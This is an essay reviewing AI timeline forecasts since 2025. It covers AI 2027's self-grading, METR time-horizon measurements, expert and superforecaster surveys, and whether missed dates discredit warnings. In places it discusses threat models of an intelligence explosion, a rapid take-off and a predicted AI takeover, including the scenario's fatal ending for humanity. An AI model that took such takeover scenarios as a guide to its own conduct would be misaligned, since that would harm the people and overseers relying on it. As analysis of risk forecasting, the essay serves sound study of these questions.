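Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, started from a more sceptical position. He assumed that people drawn to AI safety lean towards short timelines, and in 2021 his median forecast for AGI was 2060. It had fallen to 2031 when *AI 2027* was published and risen to 2035 by November 2025. The rise came partly from correcting a mistake in the group's forecasting model and partly from news about AI.

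### August 2025: "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after a long build-up, and the launch went badly. The software that chose which version of the model would answer malfunctioned, users disliked the new personality, and critics soon found silly mistakes. On the Saturday after the launch, David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reported. Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

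Sacks was disputing the idea of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI improves itself and leaves its rivals behind. His post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted in full with the economist Tyler Cowen's approval, wasn't aimed at a date. He wrote that five American companies kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability, which shouldn't be possible once a rapid take-off has begun. He added that this "could change".

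Sacks makes a good argument that no take-off had begun by August 2025, but a close race in 2025 fits *AI 2027* about as well as it fits his view. In the scenario, the take-off doesn't begin until 2027, and OpenBrain's competitors are only three to nine months behind in 2025.

Krishnan's claim was much stronger and had less support. The median forecasts behind *AI 2027* were all for 2028 or later, so none had come due. GPT-5 also didn't surprise people who followed the measurements. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a task each model can complete half the time, measuring length by the time a human professional would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, GPT-5 landed exactly on the exponential trend of earlier models. Its name had led people to expect a much bigger model than it was.

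Still, evidence from 2025 counted against the fastest forecasts, and some of the people who took short timelines most seriously changed their minds. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he now thought full automation of AI research within three years was roughly half as likely as he had previously believed. Extending the trend, he expected AI to manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. Kokotajlo discussed this with him the same month, largely agreed, and moved his own median to the end of 2029. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model reached 74.5%.

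One prominent forecast did reach its deadline around then, and failed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Six months later, the share was nearer 40% by one estimate. By the following summer Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's own code, but Amodei's forecast had not been limited to Anthropic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found this typical of AI company leaders, who tended to expect in six months what took six to eighteen. Todd also found that most other forecasters, including experts, underestimated progress.

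In August 2025, the evidence had made very short timelines less likely but had disproved only some near-term predictions. Transformer warned that policymakers might miss this distinction and see preparing for AGI as less urgent. It gave the example of Sacks, who might now have "a false sense of security". This is the cry-wolf effect, caused by a disappointing product instead of a missed date. As with the climate deadlines, nobody measured whether the disappointment changed the minds of people who had been worried.

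### January 2026: doomsday delayed

On 31 December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published a new forecasting model that gave later dates than their old one. The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner carried the same story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", moving autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* referred to a revised "doom timeline".

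Both articles were more careful than their headlines. The Guardian mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had expected a longer wait. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo's new estimate, "around 2030", but then gave 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence without explaining how the two dates were related.

The business magazine Inc did much worse. In an article that a blog reposted as *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), it reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027, but even in the scenario's fatal ending, humanity survives until 2030.

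The reply, on 27 January, mostly explained where 2034 had come from. The AI Futures Project had put its new model on a website, which by default showed the dates that followed from Lifland's assumptions. Several newspapers took these for Kokotajlo's. The website calculated each date by setting every uncertain quantity in the model to its middle value. The resulting date wasn't a median, and it can differ a good deal from the median of all the dates the model allows. Suppose a project has three stages, each with a median length of one year but some chance of taking much longer. The medians add up to three years, but the project will probably take more than that.

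So the newspapers got a delay of seven years by subtracting Kokotajlo's old most likely year from a different kind of number, based on a colleague's assumptions. Comparing his median at publication with his median in January 2026 gives a delay of about two and a half years.

The group admitted that it had made the mistake easy to make, because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's figures first. But in October, Voss (2026) still reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had revised his median from 2027 to 2034. Both figures were wrong, and by then he had been moving his dates *earlier* for six months.

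The "delay" stories got the main point right, since Kokotajlo had written that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". But the stories couldn't show that a forecast for 2027 had failed, because 2027 was still a year away.

Their timing was also unlucky. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, was preparing an explainer that winter on why experts' timelines were getting longer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he calls the explainer possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy had dismissed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, as "slop" that would take a decade to get right. Two months later, after trying the newest ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Because of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, tens of thousands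 of programmers had come to believe they could hand over whole projects to AI. Wiblin found no new breakthrough behind the change, only bigger models and more training.

### Marking the scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, which hardly any of the climate forecasters had done. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared each measurable claim about 2025 with what had happened and expressed the result as a speed, with 100% meaning that the world was keeping pace with the AI 2027 scenario. The score was roughly 65%.

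The overall figure depends a good deal on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by type gives 58–66%, while counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower range. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the overall figure to about 75%.

Individual results varied around the average. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, had slightly passed the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation had reached $500 billion, but months later than predicted. The length of coding task that AI could handle was growing at 104% of the pace in a central run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace shown on a graph published with the scenario. That graph turned out to contain an error.

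*AI 2027* did worst on the mechanism its whole scenario depends on, in which AI speeds up research into AI, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. Its authors estimated that the speed-up at that point was only about 17% of what they had predicted, mainly because they now thought they had overestimated it at the start. A sceptic could reasonably give this more weight than revenue or benchmark scores, because if AI doesn't accelerate its own development, the events the scenario describes for 2027 can't happen however much money the companies make.

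At full pace, the take-off was due to start 21 months after publication and finish by the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, by the same arithmetic, from about August 2027 to December 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't expect because growth in computing power and research staff was likely to slow. Allowing for that, they put the take-off between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Anyone who had treated the scenario as a fast but serious possibility would have been wrong by a year or two, not the seven years that headlines had suggested the month before.

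### "In 2027 After All"

On 2 April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines, with the comment "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at almost everything also moved about a year and a half earlier.

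Some of the change came from new measurements. METR had revised its tests and added new models, and the authors now thought the length of task AI could manage was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had estimated before. The rest was judgment. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need 80% reliability on tasks that take a person three years. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he lowered the task length to one year. At one doubling every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

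In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged this weak point, saying that nobody knew what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any would. It favored a new method, which estimates how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies and projects that speed-up forward. The forecast dates moved only slightly.

Then in November METR published an assessment of Anthropic made from inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the rate of progress by 1.7. On that measure, the real world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Nine months earlier, the same measure had been the scenario's worst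 result.

The authors had not seen this coming. Under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Five days after METR's report they published an update subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group used several methods to reach its new forecast of 2027, which assumed no deliberate slowdown:

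| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far its research tasks are automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that comes with each gain in general ability | July or December 2027 |
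| Keep only those runs of the earlier model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it looks because they share much of their evidence, and a lot of it concerns one company over a short period. The researchers also couldn't determine why their earlier model had been wrong, so it is hard to know how far to trust the repaired version. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and said their work might contain errors, though probably none large enough to change the conclusion.

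Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but then had second thoughts. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first objects that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate its own development, but doubt that such an AI would soon outdo experts in every other field, where data may be slow to collect. METR's report has no bearing on that doubt.

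His second objection is to the 1.7 figure. When AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more computing power for experiments, and METR had not ruled out that the added computing power explained much of the acceleration. If Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, one model implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

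Tadepalli also did not believe the reports of enormous gains in productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said that AI made their work up to twelve times faster. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which he calculated to imply a gain of about 1.3 times. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI's question compared its newest AI with an older model rather than with no AI, but that difference does not easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 1.3 and 7.

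Tadepalli also revived Sacks's argument from the year before. Google DeepMind had nearly caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in public models, apparently without an equally strong AI speeding up its research. In August 2025 a close race was little evidence against *AI 2027*, because the take-off wasn't due yet. By November 2026 one company's AI was supposed to be doing much to speed up its work, so a rival's ability to catch up was better evidence against a runaway leader.

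Others accepted the direction of the update but not its size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and worried that people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought much of the rush was late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months, and he asked why anyone had needed METR to believe them. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation introduced by Patel (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, but he and Kokotajlo agreed that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

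Press coverage also reversed. Ten months after the stories about a delay, the defence news site Defense One published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, under the headline "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year".

As of early December 2026, Krishnan's "proven wrong" looks clearly premature, though the scenario hasn't been proved right either. *AI 2027* overestimated the speed of progress in 2025, and the forecasters say they then overcorrected. Their forecast for 2027 is still open. More of their credibility now depends on it, because in April 2025 they could describe 2027 as the fast end of what they expected, and now they think it is what will probably happen. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, has gone further by predicting a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. That prediction puts a date on the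 harm itself, which the forecasters have mostly been careful not to do outside their story.

### Should the title have had a year in it?

Kokotajlo and colleagues defended concrete predictions by writing that "sticking our necks out" would make it possible to see years later who had been right. Their grading exercise supports this, because it showed a specific weakness, the missing speed-up in research, and readers could track whether it shrank or grew. Rode and Fischbeck had asked climate scientists for much the same thing.

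None of that requires a year in the title, however. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn that AI could destroy humanity, wrote in an online discussion that he had shaken his head at the title. He thought it was "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term attention, and that this would hurt others trying to raise the same alarm. He had long told people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs".

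The worry predates *AI 2027*. In 2023, when newspapers first widely covered warnings of extinction from AI, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published a caution about the coverage. He feared that if short timelines turned out to be wrong, the public might conclude that the experts had cried wolf. Gary Marcus separately argues that such warnings feed the race to build the technology.

A member of the *AI 2027* team replied to Yudkowsky that the team had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Yudkowsky conceded that his silence was "a possible error". Kokotajlo recalled that the team had held a survey on the name. His favourite had been "What 2027 Looks Like", a sequel to his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like". In hindsight, he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better.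 Someone else objected that the scenario has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like and is nearly all about how and when it arrives.

Another participant turned the criticism on Yudkowsky, who had made a bet about 2030 and posted a remark suggesting that today's small children might not live to see kindergarten. The participant argued that he too had a date, but hadn't stated it in a form that anyone could test. This seems right, and Prince Charles's hundred-month climate deadline was hard to test for the same reason. Leaving the year vague would protect the person giving the warning, but people deciding whom to believe would learn less from it.

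The best argument for the title is that it attracted attention. One person in the discussion doubted that any alternative would have attracted as much. Within weeks, the US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview. The January headlines didn't end Kokotajlo's access to politicians. He testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. But nobody can tell how much of this was due to the title and how much to a vivid story, the involvement of a former OpenAI employee and a subject that was already in the news.

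A commenter named Boaz thought the scenario's title would make little difference. If AI had changed the world enough by the end of 2027, nobody would hold the year against the authors, and if it hadn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped them. That is probably true if the forecast fails completely. It is less persuasive if the main events come a year or two late, which the authors thought most likely for most of 2026. A reader who remembers only "2027" would then wrongly dismiss the danger until it arrived. A sympathetic early reader had expected this sort of backlash and wished the authors had predicted it somewhere more visible than a footnote.

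PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, thinks governments need not settle timelines before making policy. They can require security at AI companies, or start negotiating a treaty, without knowing whether they have two years or ten. Greenblatt partly agrees. He thinks it makes little difference to most decisions whether someone's median is six years away or fifteen. But he thinks going from a 20% to a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within three years should change what people do. The November update claims a change of about that kind. If Greenblatt is right, timelines matter most when they are shortest, which is also when people who issue a mistaken public warning have the least time to recover from it.

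## Do AI experts understate the pace of progress?

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd published an essay arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026 he scored his own and other people's forecasts against what had happened in the 18 months since, and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Brysse and colleagues had looked for this kind of one-sided error in climate forecasts because they suspected that scientists avoid dramatic conclusions. The error in AI forecasts since 2025 is large and easy to document, but that reluctance doesn't explain much of it.

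### Due in 2054, solved in 2026

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, regularly asks AI researchers when AI will manage various tasks, including solving a long-standing problem of this kind. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents AI Impacts' 2024 survey of researchers who had published at top AI venues. Todd, who dates the survey to December, puts their median answer to the maths question at about 2054. In September 2026, 21 months later, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that AI had found for the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow.

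The estimate for the same task in the 2023 survey had been 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. That means about 2050, so the date moved a few years further away while AI was improving quickly. The change may be noise, because AI Impacts puts most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents.

A median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026, and a single early success might be a fluke. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. But he adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics, which makes luck an unlikely explanation.

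Other experts came closer. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI specialists and other groups. Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Helping is easier than solving, so the two surveys disagree less than the dates suggest.

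Some company leaders' forecasts were closer still. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind, working with mathematicians, would solve one of the problems within about a year and a half. OpenAI solved one first, about two months after that period ended. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with predicting the progress in maths in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

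### Three hours by the end of the year

Todd's other main example is METR's time horizon. The software tasks behind it range from small computer operations to machine-learning research, and according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task around eight times. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. A model with a three-hour horizon may finish in minutes a task that takes a person three hours.

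LEAP asked its panel about this measure between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest 80% horizon stood at 1.5 hours. Besides experts, the panel includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
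|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Todd says that AI reached three hours in April. METR published the measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, on 8 May, while the survey was still open. This beat only the public's median and fell slightly short of the other two medians, but nearly eight months of the year remained.

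The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the eight and a half months to the end of December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would reach eight hours around September 2027, whereas the experts' median date was 2030. Medians from separate questions needn't agree perfectly, but a gap of more than two years suggests that many panellists expected progress to slow sharply. The AI Futures Project had just estimated a doubling time of about four months. Extending that pace from 1.5 hours gives about 6.4 hours at the end of the year, close to Todd's own forecast of 6.

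People who work with these measurements every day have also underestimated the pace of progress. A METR researcher who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and by February thought the software engineering forecasts were "much too conservative".

### Who was furthest off?

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

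Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems with known answers. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI scored 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, for the end of 2026, and AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

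These misses aren't independent evidence, because most of the questions measure in some way how good the leading models are. Forecasters who underestimate the models will get many questions wrong at once, much as the 48 expired climate predictions all depended on one planet. Todd also chose which results to discuss, and they support a view he had already argued for in public. His own errors are harder to dismiss, because he was among the more bullish forecasters and still guessed too low on several questions.

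The ranking of superforecasters below experts may already be out of date. In the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon two years earlier than experts did, and they had changed their minds more since 2025. In both years, LEAP asked superforecasters, experts and the public to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Superforecasters who answered both times raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's ratings hardly changed.

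None of these groups' forecasts is close to the AI Futures Project's. LEAP defines AGI as an affordable commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every profession. If AGI comes this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. But the question was when most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal showed that another LEAP question had asked panellists to predict what the panel would later say, and argued that many had probably read it as a question about AI itself.

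### Radiologists, robot cars and the economy

Anyone who remembers older AI predictions will find it odd to hear that experts are too cautious. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this prediction as missed. The number of American radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024, and the country has a shortage of them.

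The Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026, and four were wrong. Those four included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The correct forecast was Eliezer Yudkowsky's, made in a bet with Paul Christiano, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

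Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) collects 29 failures from 1950 onwards, one per person. The 12 from the past decade are mostly about cars, jobs, agents and AGI. Carlos Ghosn, then running Renault and Nissan, promised self-driving cars by 2020, and the head of the ride-hailing company Lyft thought private car ownership would all but end in big American cities by 2025. Like the think tanks' lists of climate failures, this one includes only misses, so it can't show how often such people are right. It even includes a forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, though it notes that he had named only the year he thought most likely.

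Researchers as a group did better than these individuals. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers about 32 specific milestones. A writer for the magazine Asterisk checked their answers in 2023 and, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judged them "just right".

Many of the predictions that were too early concern what AI would do to an industry, while the recent ones that were too late mostly concern what models can do in a test. Hinton's remark contains both kinds of prediction. He said that AI would read scans better than radiologists, and the Ledger graded whether demand for radiologists fell. Schmidt was right about maths, but he also said in 2025 that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, which it didn't.

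Forecasters who expected small economic effects have a good record so far. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. Most forecasters agreed, and in October 2026 he still saw no large effect on GDP or employment. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of software teams, many of which now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster and still need engineers.

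In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) disputes the measurements themselves. He compared projections of METR's time horizon with figures from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks their staff give to AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If he is right, panellists who forecast low scores were wrong about the tests but may have been realistic about how useful the models would be. However, his argument can't explain why customers were paying $100 billion a year for these models sooner than superforecasters expected.

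### Timid forecasters or a misread curve?

If fear of looking alarmist made AI researchers give late dates, they should give earlier ones when nobody can identify them. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that AI Impacts publishes its survey answers without names. A researcher who privately expected AI to solve a Millennium problem by 2030 could have said so at no risk to their reputation. The median answer was still 2054, so most respondents probably believed the dates they gave.

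Anonymity may not remove reticence completely, because Brysse and colleagues thought that scientists absorb a distaste for drama during their training, and they would keep that habit when filling in an anonymous form. But when the same surveys asked about catastrophe in 2023, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace reports that respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, so the result doesn't depend on a few people who were already very worried. If respondents were willing to give extinction a 5% chance, a strong aversion to alarming conclusions is unlikely to have held them back when they forecast something as mild as a computer proving a theorem.

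In Todd's comparison, the public and the superforecasters, who don't have a scientist's training, underestimated progress at least as badly as the researchers did. The researchers' 2016 forecasts also looked about right in 2023, though a habit of caution should have made those forecasts too slow as well.

Todd's explanation is simpler and accounts for the timing. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last or fall back to the old average. He often forecast a pace between the two, but the faster pace continued.

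Todd's other mistake was arithmetical. Suppose that a model's score on a test doubles from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who thinks in percentage points expects it to gain another two points every six months, reaching 12% after two more years. If the score keeps doubling, it reaches 64%, though it can't double forever because the maximum is 100%. Todd writes that he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as going from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts then improved.

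Todd can speak only for himself, but other forecasters have misread trends in a similar way. Bio Anchors, a well-known model from 2020, estimated when companies could afford enough computing to train an AI as capable as a person. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the model underestimated the growth of "effective compute", meaning raw computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, had publicly explained her assumptions at great length, which is hard to describe as reticence. Stephanie Chan wrote that progress keeps surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". She is one of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for tools to slow AI development if necessary.

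Hansen's ice-sheet forecast extended a curve that soon levelled off, which is a reason not to judge the AI forecasters too harshly. Those who guessed in early 2025 that AI's sudden acceleration would fade were following a rule that often works. The guess was wrong, and AI researchers who made it erred on the reassuring side, but a forecaster could make it without being timid.

### What researchers keep to themselves

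AI researchers have a tradition of reticence that grew out of earlier overpromising. In the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, funding for AI collapsed after researchers had promised far more than they could deliver. These "AI winters" gave the field a bad name, and academics learned to stress solid results over predictions. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic recalls a gathering of futurists and AI researchers less than a decade ago where a stranger sat down and asked, in all sincerity, when the intelligence explosion would happen. The academics there disliked such speculation.

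This resembles NASA's decision to stop issuing early warnings after the Arctic ozone hole failed to appear in 1992. The evidence about AI is one person's first-hand recollection of people who avoided giving dates at all. It doesn't show that they privately expected AI to arrive sooner than they let on.

Researchers like that may not answer surveys. About 15% of those AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Grace knows of a few who didn't respond because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up 10% of nonrespondents. She doubts the figure and thinks the effect would be small anyway. But 10% would be roughly 1,700 people, compared with the 2,778 who answered, enough to move the median a lot if their views all lean the same way. She describes them as the opposite of the researchers who take part because they are worried about AI, so they may well be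 sceptics, whose answers would have made the forecast dates even later.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Professional caution could explain the difference, but it could also arise because people who expect explosive growth have more reason to join a company trying to bring it about. Company staff also see models before outsiders do. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies and governments to increasingly keep their best coding and research systems for internal use. If that happens, outsiders will be forecasting from old information even if they aren't cautious.

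The most direct testimony came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". Hansen made almost the same complaint about glaciologists but couldn't name anyone who would agree in public, whereas Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) lists several people who publicly agreed with Coxon within three days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about what colleagues believe and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also agreed.

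That is better evidence than the remarks at Amherst, because these people gave their names and came from competing companies. But Zeteo listed people who supported Coxon, so the list doesn't show how many colleagues disagree. They mostly confirmed that the fear is common, but the claim that executives tone it down for journalists rests mainly on Coxon, who didn't say which executives or what they had left out.

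It is also evidence about danger more than speed. Executives have reasons to sound calm about the risk of catastrophe, but a company raising money gains from telling investors that its product will soon improve enormously. Company leaders have given some of the earliest dates, and in Todd's scoring they are the only group whose forecasts were mostly too early.

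## Does a missed date discredit the next warning?

Critics of "twelve years left" feared that people would stop listening once the date had passed, and Yudkowsky had the same fear about *AI 2027*. Simple probability can show how much trust a forecaster should lose after a missed date, but how much they actually lose depends on how people behave. Most of the evidence on that comes from weather warnings, especially for tornadoes.

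### Ana, Ben and the quiet years

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, disagree about when an event will happen. Ana's median estimate is three years away and Ben's is twenty. For simplicity, each assumes the chance is the same every year, which makes it 20.6% a year for Ana and 3.4% for Ben. An onlooker is sure that one of them is right but at first has no idea which.

Three years pass without the event, an outcome to which Ana had given a 50% chance and Ben a 90% chance. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, the onlooker should now weigh them in the ratio 50 to 90, so Ana has a 36% chance of being right.

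| Quiet years so far | Chance Ana gave this | Chance Ben gave this | Chance that Ana is right | Onlooker's chance of the event in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | n/a | 50% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 50% | 90% | 36% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 25% | 81% | 24% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 71% | 12% | 5.5% |

After six years Ana has deservedly lost half her credibility. But the figures in the last column fall more slowly, and they matter more to someone deciding whether to prepare.

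How much a missed date should discredit a forecaster depends on how sure she was. If Carla had said that the event would certainly happen in year two, her forecast would be wrong once the year ended without it, and no later evidence could change that. If she had given a 90% chance that it would happen within two years, the miss would lower the probability that she, rather than Ben, is right from 50% to about 10%.

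Few real forecasters think the chance is the same every year. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to grow as the systems improve, so they lose less credibility when the early years are quiet. If nothing happens in year one, a forecaster who thought the event impossible that year even gains slightly in credibility relative to Ben, who had given the event a 3.4% chance.

Quiet years are also only part of the evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben had disagreed about how fast AI's scores on some test would rise, and the actual rise was four times as likely on Ana's view as on Ben's. After three quiet years, this raises her chance of being right from 36% to 69%. Evidence more than 1.8 times as likely on her view would outweigh the three quiet years, and evidence more than 3.25 times as likely would outweigh six. Lifland and colleagues could therefore reasonably bring their forecast forward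 in November 2026, although no superhuman AI researcher had appeared. But unlike counting years, deciding that some piece of progress was "four times as likely" on one view takes judgment. Forecasters attached to a theory may judge in its favor, so it helps if they write down beforehand what they expect to see.

If people acted on a warning, the absence of a disaster is also poor evidence that the warning was wrong. For example, programmers spent more than a decade before 2000 fixing the "Y2K" bug in software that stored the year as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people now remember the warnings as a panic.

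### Six villagers and three sheep

It can be right to warn of something that probably won't happen. Meteorologists use a rule that a precaution is worth taking when the probability of a disaster is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. Roulston and Smith apply this rule to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. If six villagers run up the hill and each give up an hour's work at $10, the total cost is $60. If a wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each, the village loses $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his shouts could be false alarms. On these figures, the villagers were wrong to stop responding after two or three.

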